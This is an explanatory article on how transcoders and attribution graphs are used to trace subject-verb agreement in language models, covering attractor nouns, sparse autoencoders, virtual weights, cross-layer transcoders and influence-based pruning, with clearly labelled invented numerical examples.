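# Transcoder circuits and attribution graphs for grammatical agreement in language models

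## What is grammatical agreement, and what is a feature circuit?

Grammatical agreement requires one word's form to match a property of another word, such as number or gender. In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". Language models, which write by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, mostly get this right, although nobody programs the rule into them. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, studies how they do it. Agreement suits the field because the rule is short and the right answer is rarely in doubt. Two of its newer tools are transcoders, which are sparse networks that stand in for part of a language model, and attribution graphs, which researchers build from transcoders to trace a single prediction back to its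 causes.

### Agreement at a distance

Most English agreement is easy. The subject is often right next to the verb, so a program that ignored grammar would still do well. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) gave a small neural network only the common nouns from Wikipedia sentences, in order, and it still predicted whether the coming verb was singular or plural about 95% of the time. One of their sentences has become the standard example of the harder cases: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table."

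Here "cabinet" is closer to the verb than "keys", and it is singular. A noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. The heuristic "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever that noun is an attractor. People make this mistake too. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a 1991 experiment by Bock and Miller in which speakers who heard the opening "the key to the cabinets" often continued with "are".

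Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict the verb's number from all the words before the verb. It erred on 0.83% of cases overall, on roughly 6% when the last intervening noun was an attractor, and on 17.6% when four attractors intervened. A similar network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Today's models are far better, but attractors still reduce their accuracy, as *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes in its review of several such findings. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) measured 94.8% accuracy at the end of training in pythia-1b, an openly available model with about a billion parameters. The errors occurred on sentences where a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb.

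Their test uses minimal pairs, prompts that differ only in the subject's number:

- The key to the cabinet → is
- The keys to the cabinet → are

The model passes only if it gives the right verb the higher probability in both prompts. "Cabinet" is an attractor only in the second prompt, since in the first it has the same number as the subject. The prompts differ only in the number of the subject, so any difference in the model's output or internal activity must come from that. Researchers build the same kind of pair for simpler sentences ("The parents are") and for harder ones in which a relative clause separates subject and verb ("The athlete that the managers like does").

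Yao and colleagues list what even a minimal mechanism has to do with such a prompt: register the number of the subject, carry that information to the position where the verb comes next, and favour the matching verb form there. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had given a similar list for an older kind of network, and they counted matching nouns to verbs as a separate task. They were right to, because an account of agreement that omits this task leaves out the hard part. Registering that "keys" is plural takes little more than a dictionary, but identifying "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the subject takes something like syntax.

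### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In pythia-1b, each vector has 2,048 numbers. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at a given token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every layer reads from and writes to. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can separate it into its terms and measure how much each earlier component contributed.

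Attention heads move information between positions. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the output of a head at position i is

headᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

The attention pattern Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i reads from each position j up to and including itself. The head computes this pattern with its query and key (QK) weights. Its OV weights, the matrix W_OV, determine what it copies from the positions it attends to. Where a head reads is therefore separable from what it copies. At "cabinet", a head might place most of its attention on "keys", and its OV weights would then determine whether it copies plurality or only, say, the topic of locks.

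An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero) to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Pythia-1b has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or about 131,000 in all.

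After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

MLP layers never mix positions, so only attention can carry grammatical number from "keys" to "cabinet", the position from which the model predicts the verb. Both attention and MLP layers can help register the number or favour a verb form. The mechanism that Yao and colleagues isolated in pythia-1b fits this pattern, with ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the position of the prediction.

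### Why researchers look for features

Individual neurons are often poor units for explaining an MLP layer because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. In one case, a network had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties often occurred together, it stored only the two most important. When each occurred rarely, it stored more than two by giving them overlapping directions, which caused some interference. If large models do the same, "plural noun" may be a direction that runs across hundreds of neurons, each of which also helps represent other properties.

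Recent work has challenged that account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant function, but concede that some are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron made two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results concern neurons in general, not grammar, but they leave open whether researchers need a substitute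 for neurons.

The substitute that the field adopted is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An SAE takes the activation vector x at one place in a model and rewrites it as

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, each fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on the current input, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the reconstruction error. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total activation of the features, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. There are many more features than dimensions, sixty-four times as many in the SAEs from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Ideally each feature is active for a single recognisable property of the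 text, but training does not guarantee this. A label such as "plural noun" is a person's interpretation of the examples on which the feature is active. The error is also not negligible, since ε(x) accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations in the *Sparse Feature Circuits* SAEs.

### Circuits, and how to score them

A circuit is a part of the model responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work follows. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the influences of one component on another, and a circuit is a subgraph. Nodes may be attention heads, neurons or SAE features; Marks and colleagues published agreement circuits made of SAE features. The same unit at two token positions usually counts as two nodes, so a plural feature at "keys" and the same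 feature at "cabinet" are separate nodes.

To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate nodes, which means replacing their activations with values that don't depend on the prompt. Setting activations to zero can disrupt later layers, which may depend on a component's usual level of output. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. If half of those prompts have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the average removes information about the subject's number but keeps what the prompts share, such as the presence of a noun in that position.

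The behaviour also needs a measure. For agreement it is normally the logit difference:

m = logit(correct verb form) − logit(wrong verb form)

This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 0 means the model gives both forms the same probability, and a difference of 3 means it gives the correct form about twenty times the probability of the other.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, following Marks and colleagues, score circuits with two ratios. Write m(M) for the average logit difference of the full model M, m(∅) for the average with every candidate node ablated, m(C) for the average with everything outside circuit C ablated, and m(M∖C) for the average with only the circuit ablated. Then

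faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

circuit completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because the circuit alone preserves the behaviour, and a circuit completeness of 0, because removing the circuit eliminates the behaviour. Despite its name, a high completeness score means that the circuit is incomplete.

Some invented numbers show how this works.

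| Run (invented example) | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 |
| Everything ablated | 0.2 |
| Only the circuit intact | 2.5 |
| Only the circuit ablated | 0.9 |

Faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.3 / 2.8, or about 0.82. Circuit completeness is (0.9 − 0.2) / 2.8 = 0.25.

Faithfulness subtracts the baseline m(∅) because a model may favour one verb form whatever the subject. Very early in training, for example, the models that Yao and colleagues studied always gave the singular verb the higher probability. If the test prompts were all singular and the fully ablated model scored 2.0, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of only 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5, because most of its score of 2.5 would not depend on the subject.

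In the table's example, the two scores correctly add up to more than 1. The circuit alone restores 82% of the effect, yet a quarter of the effect remains when the circuit is removed, so the model must have another way to produce the correct verb. Wang and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on a different task, completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Certain heads began to copy the name only after the heads that normally do so had been ablated. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Yao and colleagues found neurons in pythia-1b that work against the correct verb form, and a circuit that left them out could produce a larger logit difference than the whole model.

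Faithfulness scores also depend on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested the name-completion circuit and got consistently lower faithfulness when the replacement activations came from individual other prompts instead of an average. Ablating edges instead of nodes also changed the score. A faithfulness of 0.8 in one study and 0.7 in another may therefore differ only because the studies used different procedures.

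### What an autoencoder leaves out

Suppose an SAE on the input side of an MLP layer has a feature for plural nouns, and an SAE on the output side has a feature that favours plural verbs. In general, we cannot tell from the SAEs alone whether the layer uses the first feature to compute the second, because each SAE describes the activations at only one place. The computation between them still runs through the original neurons, and an SAE feature typically involves a great many of them.

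The connection between the two features depends on the rest of the sentence, because each neuron it runs through is nonlinear. Suppose the plural feature contributes +1 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If everything else in the residual stream contributes −2, the neuron stays at zero and the feature has no effect through it. If everything else contributes +1, the neuron passes on the feature's whole contribution. The connection runs through thousands of such neurons, so its strength has to be measured separately for each prompt.

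Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use surnames to illustrate the limits of experiments on a single input. Such an experiment may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without the later one. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general result but doesn't explain what happens in any particular sentence. They instead used transcoders, sparse networks that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

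## How does a transcoder separate fixed connections from the input?

A transcoder confines an MLP layer's nonlinearity to the activations of its features. The connection from a feature in one layer to a feature in a later layer is then a fixed product of trained weights, unless the path between them runs through attention. In agreement, information about grammatical number can only get from "keys" to "cabinet" through attention, so an important part of the connection still changes with the sentence.

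### Why an autoencoder connection changes with the sentence

Take again an SAE on each side of an MLP layer, with one active feature in each. A small increase in the earlier feature changes the later one in some proportion. This proportion is the slope, or derivative, of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and the table of slopes for every pair of features is the Jacobian. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for connections between SAE features, writes the Jacobian as a product of matrices. For a single pair of features it comes to

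slope = Σₖ uₖ · φ′(hₖ) · wₖ

The sum runs over the layer's neurons. The number wₖ is how much one unit of the earlier feature adds to the input of neuron k, and uₖ is how much one unit of that neuron's output adds to the later feature. Both come from trained weights, so they stay the same for every sentence. The middle factor, the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function at its total input hₖ, changes with the rest of the sentence. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

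An example with two neurons shows how one feature's effect on another depends on which neurons are on. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each unit of a "plural noun" feature adds 1 to the input of both neurons. Each unit of the first neuron's output adds 0.8 to a "plural verb" feature, and each unit of the second's subtracts 0.3. The slope, which is the change in the "plural verb" feature per unit of the "plural noun" feature, is 0.8 if only the first neuron is on, −0.3 if only the second is on, 0.5 if both are on, and 0 if both are off. If the four cases are equally common, the average slope is 0.25, which is not the slope in any of them.

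Researchers usually estimate the earlier feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by this slope. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that both factors depend on the input, so an edge measured on one sentence may have a different size or sign on another.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains the two SAEs together and encourages most entries of their Jacobian to be near zero, so that each feature affects few others. This leaves fewer connections to examine, but each one still includes the slope of the neurons' nonlinearity as a factor.

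### The transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues get rid of the sum over neurons by replacing the layer. Others had already proposed transcoders, but without exploring them in any depth. A transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the original, and training keeps most of its hidden units at zero on any given token. Each hidden unit is a feature. If x is the vector that enters the MLP layer, the activation of feature i is

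aᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

and the transcoder's output is

T(x) = a₁(x)·d₁ + a₂(x)·d₂ + … + b

The encoder vector eᵢ determines which inputs activate the feature. The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the output when it is active. The terms cᵢ and b are constants. Training minimises

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ · [a₁(x) + a₂(x) + …]

The first term is the squared distance between the real layer's output and the transcoder's. The second is the total activation of the features, weighted by λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of the layer.

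A transcoder can have the same equations and penalty as an SAE and differ only in its training target. An SAE learns to reconstruct its own input, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each transcoder feature therefore has an encoder vector in the layer's input space and a decoder vector in its output space, with a single ReLU in between. One feature can represent both a condition, such as a plural noun in the input, and what the layer adds to the residual stream when that condition holds.

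### How transcoders compared with autoencoders in 2024

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoders are less accurate than SAEs or need more active features, as one might expect because predicting a layer's output from its input seems harder than reproducing a vector. They used GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), pythia-410m and pythia-1.4b, which were small models even in 2024. They studied layer 8 in GPT-2 small and layer 15 in the other two, and trained the SAEs on that layer's MLP output.

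They measured sparsity by the average number of features active per token. To measure fidelity, they replaced the MLP layer with the transcoder, or the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 3.2 million tokens of web text. They varied λ to plot the tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity for each kind of dictionary. The transcoders' curves were about as good as the SAEs', or better.

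Two details limit what we can conclude from this result. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate by tuning transcoders and then used it for both transcoders and SAEs, which may have handicapped the SAEs. Also, a single layer of GPT-2 small has little effect on the average prediction, so even a poor copy of the layer raises the loss only slightly. All the losses in the comparison lie between roughly 3.6 and 3.7, from the intact model to a version in which the layer always gives its average output.

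To compare how interpretable the features were to humans, they drew 50 random features from a pythia-410m transcoder and 50 from an SAE, this time trained on the MLP layer's input so that both encoders read the same activations. They shuffled the features and judged each from the passages that activated it most, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
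|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

The features in the last row are also counted in the first. With 50 features on each side, the difference between 41 and 38 could easily be chance. The difference between 6 and 16 is larger and is more relevant to grammar, because a feature that responds to one word regardless of its surroundings cannot indicate whether that word is the subject.

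None of these tests was about grammar, though. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on agreement across an attractor, so a transcoder could lose that ability almost entirely with little effect on the average loss.

### Splitting a connection into two factors

Let feature j belong to the transcoder of a later layer, at the same token position as feature i. Before its ReLU, feature j computes the dot product eⱼ · x′, where x′ is the residual stream at the later layer. The residual stream is a sum, and one of its terms is the output of the earlier MLP layer, which the transcoder approximates as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so each earlier feature has a term of its own:

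contribution of i to j = aᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the input. The second is a single number computed from two trained vectors, so it is the same for every sentence. It is called a virtual weight because it works like a weight between two neurons, although neither the model nor the transcoders store it.

Dunefsky and colleagues make three simplifications in their full derivation, which is in an appendix. They assume that the later feature is active, since otherwise its ReLU outputs zero whatever feature i contributes. They leave out the constant terms. They also treat the transcoder's output as equal to the MLP layer's, so the formula is only as accurate as that approximation.

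The nonlinearity is still inside aᵢ(x), but it is now a single ReLU whose input is a sum of contributions from still earlier features, so the same formula applies one step further back. Researchers can list the features that contribute most to j, then the main contributors to each of those, and continue back to the words of the prompt. With an SAE on the MLP layer's output, only the first of these steps works. Like a transcoder feature, an SAE feature has a fixed decoder vector, and only the residual stream lies between it and a later encoder vector. But explaining what activated the SAE feature requires going back through the layer's neurons, whose slopes depend on the input.

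The original neurons allow the same factorisation, since each has fixed input weights, fixed output weights and one nonlinearity. The case for transcoders over neurons is instead that fewer of their features are active at once and that people can interpret those features more easily.

In the first layer, the fixed factor can be calculated for every token in the vocabulary without any example sentences. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with a token's embedding, the vector that the model first assigns to that token, gives the token's direct effect on the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call the resulting list of scores a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for surnames, mostly Polish ones. A "plural noun" feature in the same layer should be just as easy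 to recognise from high scores for "keys", "parents" and "managers".

### The path through an attention head

The formula so far covers two features at the same position. Now let feature i be active at position s, and let feature j be at a later position t. An attention head between them adds Aₜₛ · W_OV · xₛ to the residual stream at t, where Aₜₛ is how much t reads from s. One of the terms in xₛ is aᵢ(xₛ)·dᵢ. Following that term through the head gives

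contribution of i at s to j at t = aᵢ(xₛ) · Aₜₛ · (eⱼ · W_OV · dᵢ)

The last factor is fixed because it contains only trained weights: the source's decoder vector, the head's OV matrix and the target's encoder vector. Two factors now vary with the input instead of one: the source feature's activation and the attention weight. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights from the model's run on the given prompt and treat them as constants, without trying to explain them.

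Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) published a related method for GPT-2 small a month earlier in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. The method inserts SAEs and transcoders side by side. They describe the resulting graph as strictly linear with respect to OV and MLP circuits, which leaves out the QK weights that set the attention pattern.

Layer normalisation adds another variable factor. Before a transformer's attention or MLP layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a scale, roughly the standard deviation of its entries. This scale depends on the whole vector and hence on the sentence. A path through one head meets it twice, once at s when the head reads and once at t when the later MLP layer reads:

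contribution = aᵢ(xₛ) · Aₜₛ · (eⱼ · W_OV · dᵢ) / (σₛ · σₜ)

The scale σₜ changes all contributions to feature j by the same factor, but σₛ can differ between source positions and so can change which source contributes more. Dunefsky and colleagues treat these scales as constants too.

### "The keys to the cabinet" in numbers

Suppose a late layer has a "plural verb next" feature, and one attention head supplies it with information about grammatical number. The prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", so the model predicts the verb from the position of "cabinet". All the numerical values are invented, and the normalisation scales are set to 1.

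| Source | Activation | Attention | Fixed weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural noun" at "keys" | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| "singular noun" at "cabinet" | 3.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | | 0.9 |

The remaining 0.2 of the head's attention goes to "The", "to" and "the", which contribute nothing here. If the constant term is zero, "plural verb next" has an activation of 0.9, which makes the model more likely to predict "are".

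In the other half of the minimal pair, "The key to the cabinet", the "plural noun" feature is inactive and "singular noun" is active at both nouns. "Singular noun" has an activation of 4.0 at "key", and the attention is the same as before, so "key" contributes 4.0 × 0.6 × (−0.5) = −1.2. "Cabinet" again contributes −0.3. The total is −1.5, so the ReLU leaves "plural verb next" at zero. The same fixed weights give the right result in both prompts.

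Swapping the two attention weights in the plural prompt puts 0.2 on "keys" and 0.6 on "cabinet". The contributions become 0.4 and −0.9, so the total is −0.5 and the feature switches off. This removes the model's evidence for a plural verb, even though the activations and fixed weights feeding the feature stay the same. With these activations, the total becomes negative when "cabinet" gets more than four-thirds as much attention as "keys".

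The fixed weights thus encode something like "plural nouns favour plural verbs", which applies to any plural noun, including an attractor. In this example, the head's attention pattern picks out the subject, and that pattern is in the variable part.

### What is fixed and what is not

| Quantity | Same for every input? |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder vectors, and their dot products | Yes |
| OV weights, and their products with those vectors | Yes |
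| Direct effect of each token's embedding on a feature, before normalisation | Yes |
| Activation of the source feature | No |
| Attention weights | No |
| Normalisation scales | No |
| Whether the target feature is active | No |
| The transcoder's error | No |

Only part of what a transcoder computes is fixed across inputs, but papers often describe all of it that way. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies transcoders to models of single-cell data, states that SAEs find input-dependent features while transcoders "extract input-invariant features". Its own formula contradicts this, since it multiplies a fixed dot product by an activation that the paper labels as input-dependent. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, is more careful. It describes the connection between two transcoder features as fixed "on a path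 through MLPs alone", and its graphs remain specific to the prompt because the method freezes attention separately for each one.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for language models. It divides the influence of one feature on another into three kinds of path. A direct path through the residual stream contributes the source's activation times a constant virtual weight. The contribution of a direct path through one or more attention heads also scales with the product of their attention weights. An indirect path runs through other features.

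A pair of features generally has many such paths, and the total connection is their sum. Even the sign of this sum can depend on the sentence, although the fixed weights stay the same. For example, suppose two heads link "plural noun" to "plural verb next", with fixed weights of 0.5 and −0.3. If the first head puts 0.6 of its attention on the noun and the second 0.1, each unit of the noun feature's activation contributes 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, which supports the verb feature. If the two attention weights are swapped, each unit contributes 0.05 − 0.18 = −0.13, which opposes it.

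Indirect paths also vary with the input because the features along them can be on or off. Suppose a "plural noun" feature adds to a "plural subject" feature, which in turn adds to "plural verb next". If other inputs keep "plural subject" well below its threshold, a small increase in "plural noun" has no effect on "plural verb next" by this route. The two neurons in the earlier example behave the same way. Transcoders do not remove this on-or-off behaviour, but they reduce the number of units to keep track of, and ideally each unit has a recognisable meaning.

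The fixed part shows how much the source feature would push the target along this path, before normalisation, if it became active by one unit. It doesn't show how often the source is active or whether the two features ever occur together, and a pair that never does can still have a large virtual weight. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, faced this limitation when they tried to describe features from weights alone. They kept only unusually strong connections, used them to predict which tokens should activate a feature, and then ran the model to check. The check was necessary because many features depend on context, and even strong connections did not always hold from one context to another. A feature for plural subjects, as opposed to plural nouns, would have to depend on context.

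The term "virtual weight" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Ameisen and colleagues use it both for the constant dot product and for the weight of an edge in one prompt's graph, which includes that prompt's attention weights and normalisation scales. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it only in the second sense, as a local derivative with everything nonlinear frozen at its value on the prompt. In this sense, the virtual weight between the same two features can differ from one prompt to another, even though the trained weights are the same.

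## How is an attribution graph built for one sentence?

Activations, attention weights and normalisation scales vary from sentence to sentence, but each has a definite value on a single prompt. Researchers can multiply these values into the model's fixed weights to get one number for each connection. An attribution graph collects these numbers for one prompt and one prediction. A 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, including the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes such graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds in general.

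The standard procedure comes from Ameisen and colleagues. They train the transcoders once for each model and repeat the remaining steps for every prompt. The prompt here is again "The keys to the cabinet".

### Transcoders that write to many layers

The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to the output of the layer they read from. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature also reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and every later layer. In a 12-layer model, a feature in layer 3 would have ten decoder vectors.

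The activation of feature i in layer ℓ is

aᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · x_ℓ)

where JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer m is a sum over all features in layers 1 to m:

ŷₘ = Σᵢ aᵢ · dᵢ,ₘ

Here dᵢ,ₘ is the decoder vector with which feature i writes to layer m. Training adjusts all layers together to minimise

loss = Σₘ ‖yₘ − ŷₘ‖² + λ · Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

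The first term is the squared error summed over layers, where yₘ is the real MLP output. The second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together, prevents training from lowering the penalty by pairing tiny activations with huge decoder vectors. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) adds a third term to discourage features that never activate.

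The extra decoder vectors shorten the paths in a graph because models write the same information at several layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Each layer normalises what it reads, so information written early shrinks relative to the rest unless later layers write it again. With PLTs, a plural subject might therefore appear as a chain of "plural noun" features at "keys", one in each of several layers. A single CLT feature can write to all those layers, so one node can replace the chain.

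Ameisen and colleagues found such a chain on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which is not a grammatical task. The PLT graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT reduced it to features in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. A long chain also breaks if a single feature is missing. But the CLT's shortcut can hide something the model really does. The PLT graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other in successive layers, and the CLT graph did not show this.

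A CLT also takes a lot of compute to train. For a model with n layers, it has about n/2 times as many decoder parameters as PLTs with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 chips.

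### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

The replacement model uses the CLT's estimates in place of all the MLP outputs. It is too inaccurate to explain individual predictions, because errors in early layers carry over into later ones. Even with the largest CLT for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts.

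They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's error at every layer m and position t:

εₘ,ₜ = yₘ,ₜ − ŷₘ,ₜ

They then add these errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the same run. On this prompt, every activation and logit now equals the original model's.

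The match is guaranteed however bad the transcoder is. Even a transcoder with no active features would produce a match, because the errors would contain the whole output of every MLP layer. It matters how much the errors contribute, so the graph includes them as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If the transcoder fails to capture how an MLP layer represents the plural at "keys", the plural information enters the graph at an error node and can't be traced back to the word.

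Freezing leaves each feature's JumpReLU as the only nonlinear step, because attention and normalisation now act on the residual stream only through fixed multiplications. A feature's pre-activation, the input to its JumpReLU, is therefore exactly the sum of contributions from tokens, features and errors, plus a constant if the transcoder has one.

### Computing the edges

Each of these contributions is an edge of the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is

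A(s→t) = aₛ · Σₘ (dₛ,ₘ · gₘ)

The sum runs from the source's layer up to the last layer before the target's. The vector gₘ is the change in the target's pre-activation per unit change in what layer m writes at the source's position. It equals the target's encoder vector multiplied by a Jacobian of the frozen model, which sums over every path through attention heads and residual connections. The earlier example with a single head, 4.0 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2, is the simplest case. For an edge from a token or an error node, the embedding or the error vector replaces the activation and decoder vectors.

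One backward pass finds all the edges into a target. It works like the pass that computes gradients in training, but starts from the target's encoder vector and treats the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants. It gives gₘ for every earlier layer and position, leaving one dot product to compute for each source. The number of passes therefore grows with the number of target nodes, not the number of source-target pairs.

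Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present an open-source library for the method in *circuit-tracer*, contrast attribution graphs with earlier feature circuits. Those circuits were first built by setting each active feature to zero in turn, which took one model run per feature. The gradient approximations that replaced this gave lower-quality estimates. Transcoder edges are exact, but only for the local replacement model. In the original model, changing the "plural noun" feature could also change the attention pattern or the transcoder's errors, both of which the edge calculation holds constant.

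### Which output to trace

By default, circuit-tracer starts the backward passes from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. This is sensible for a question like "why did the model output 'Austin'?" but poor for agreement. Much of what makes "are" likely after "The keys to the cabinet" is unrelated to number, such as the evidence that a verb is due and that a form of "be" would fit.

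The alternative is to trace the logit difference between "are" and "is". Apart from the final normalisation and any constants, each logit is the dot product of the last residual stream x with a fixed vector for that token, called its unembedding vector u. The difference is then

logit(are) − logit(is) = (u_are − u_is) · x

so the backward pass can start from the single vector u_are − u_is. In this invented example, two features are active at "cabinet":

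| Feature | Adds to "are" | Adds to "is" | Adds to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "form of *be* next" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| "plural verb next" | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2.8 |

If the graph traces only the logit of "are", the first feature looks more important than the second. Tracing the logit difference removes the first feature, along with earlier features that matter only because they activate it.

The difference still includes some effects unrelated to the subject, such as that of a feature that slightly promotes "are" in every sentence. A user can identify such a feature only by comparison with the singular prompt, "The key to the cabinet", where it would be just as active. The difference also covers only one pair of verb forms, although a user could add the vectors for "were" minus "was" or "have" minus "has".

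Hanna and colleagues describe logit differences as a supported target. According to release notes from Decode Research, which maintains the library, users could trace only the most likely tokens until version 0.4.0, released in February 2026, let them choose any token or vector. A published agreement graph may therefore trace either a logit difference or the most likely tokens, and the two are not directly comparable.

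### Pruning

About a hundred features are active at each token position in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by influence, which measures how much a node affects the output through all paths combined.

To compute influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of the edges into the same node. Each edge then becomes a share of the receiving node's input. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the summed strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of shares, then

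B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

contains the influence of every node on every other. If the graph has several output tokens, the method averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

The following graph for "The keys to the cabinet" extends the earlier example with two error nodes. All the numbers are invented.

| From | To | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| token "keys" | "plural noun" | 4.0 | 1.00 |
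| token "cabinet" | "singular noun" | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| "plural noun" | "plural verb next" | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| "singular noun" | "plural verb next" | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| early error | "plural verb next" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "plural verb next" | "are" minus "is" | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| late error | "are" minus "is" | 0.7 | 0.20 |

"Plural verb next" has an influence of 0.80. "Plural noun" has 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, and its only source, the token "keys", also has 0.48. Each error has 0.20, and "singular noun" and the token "cabinet" have 0.12 each. These influences add up to 2.40.

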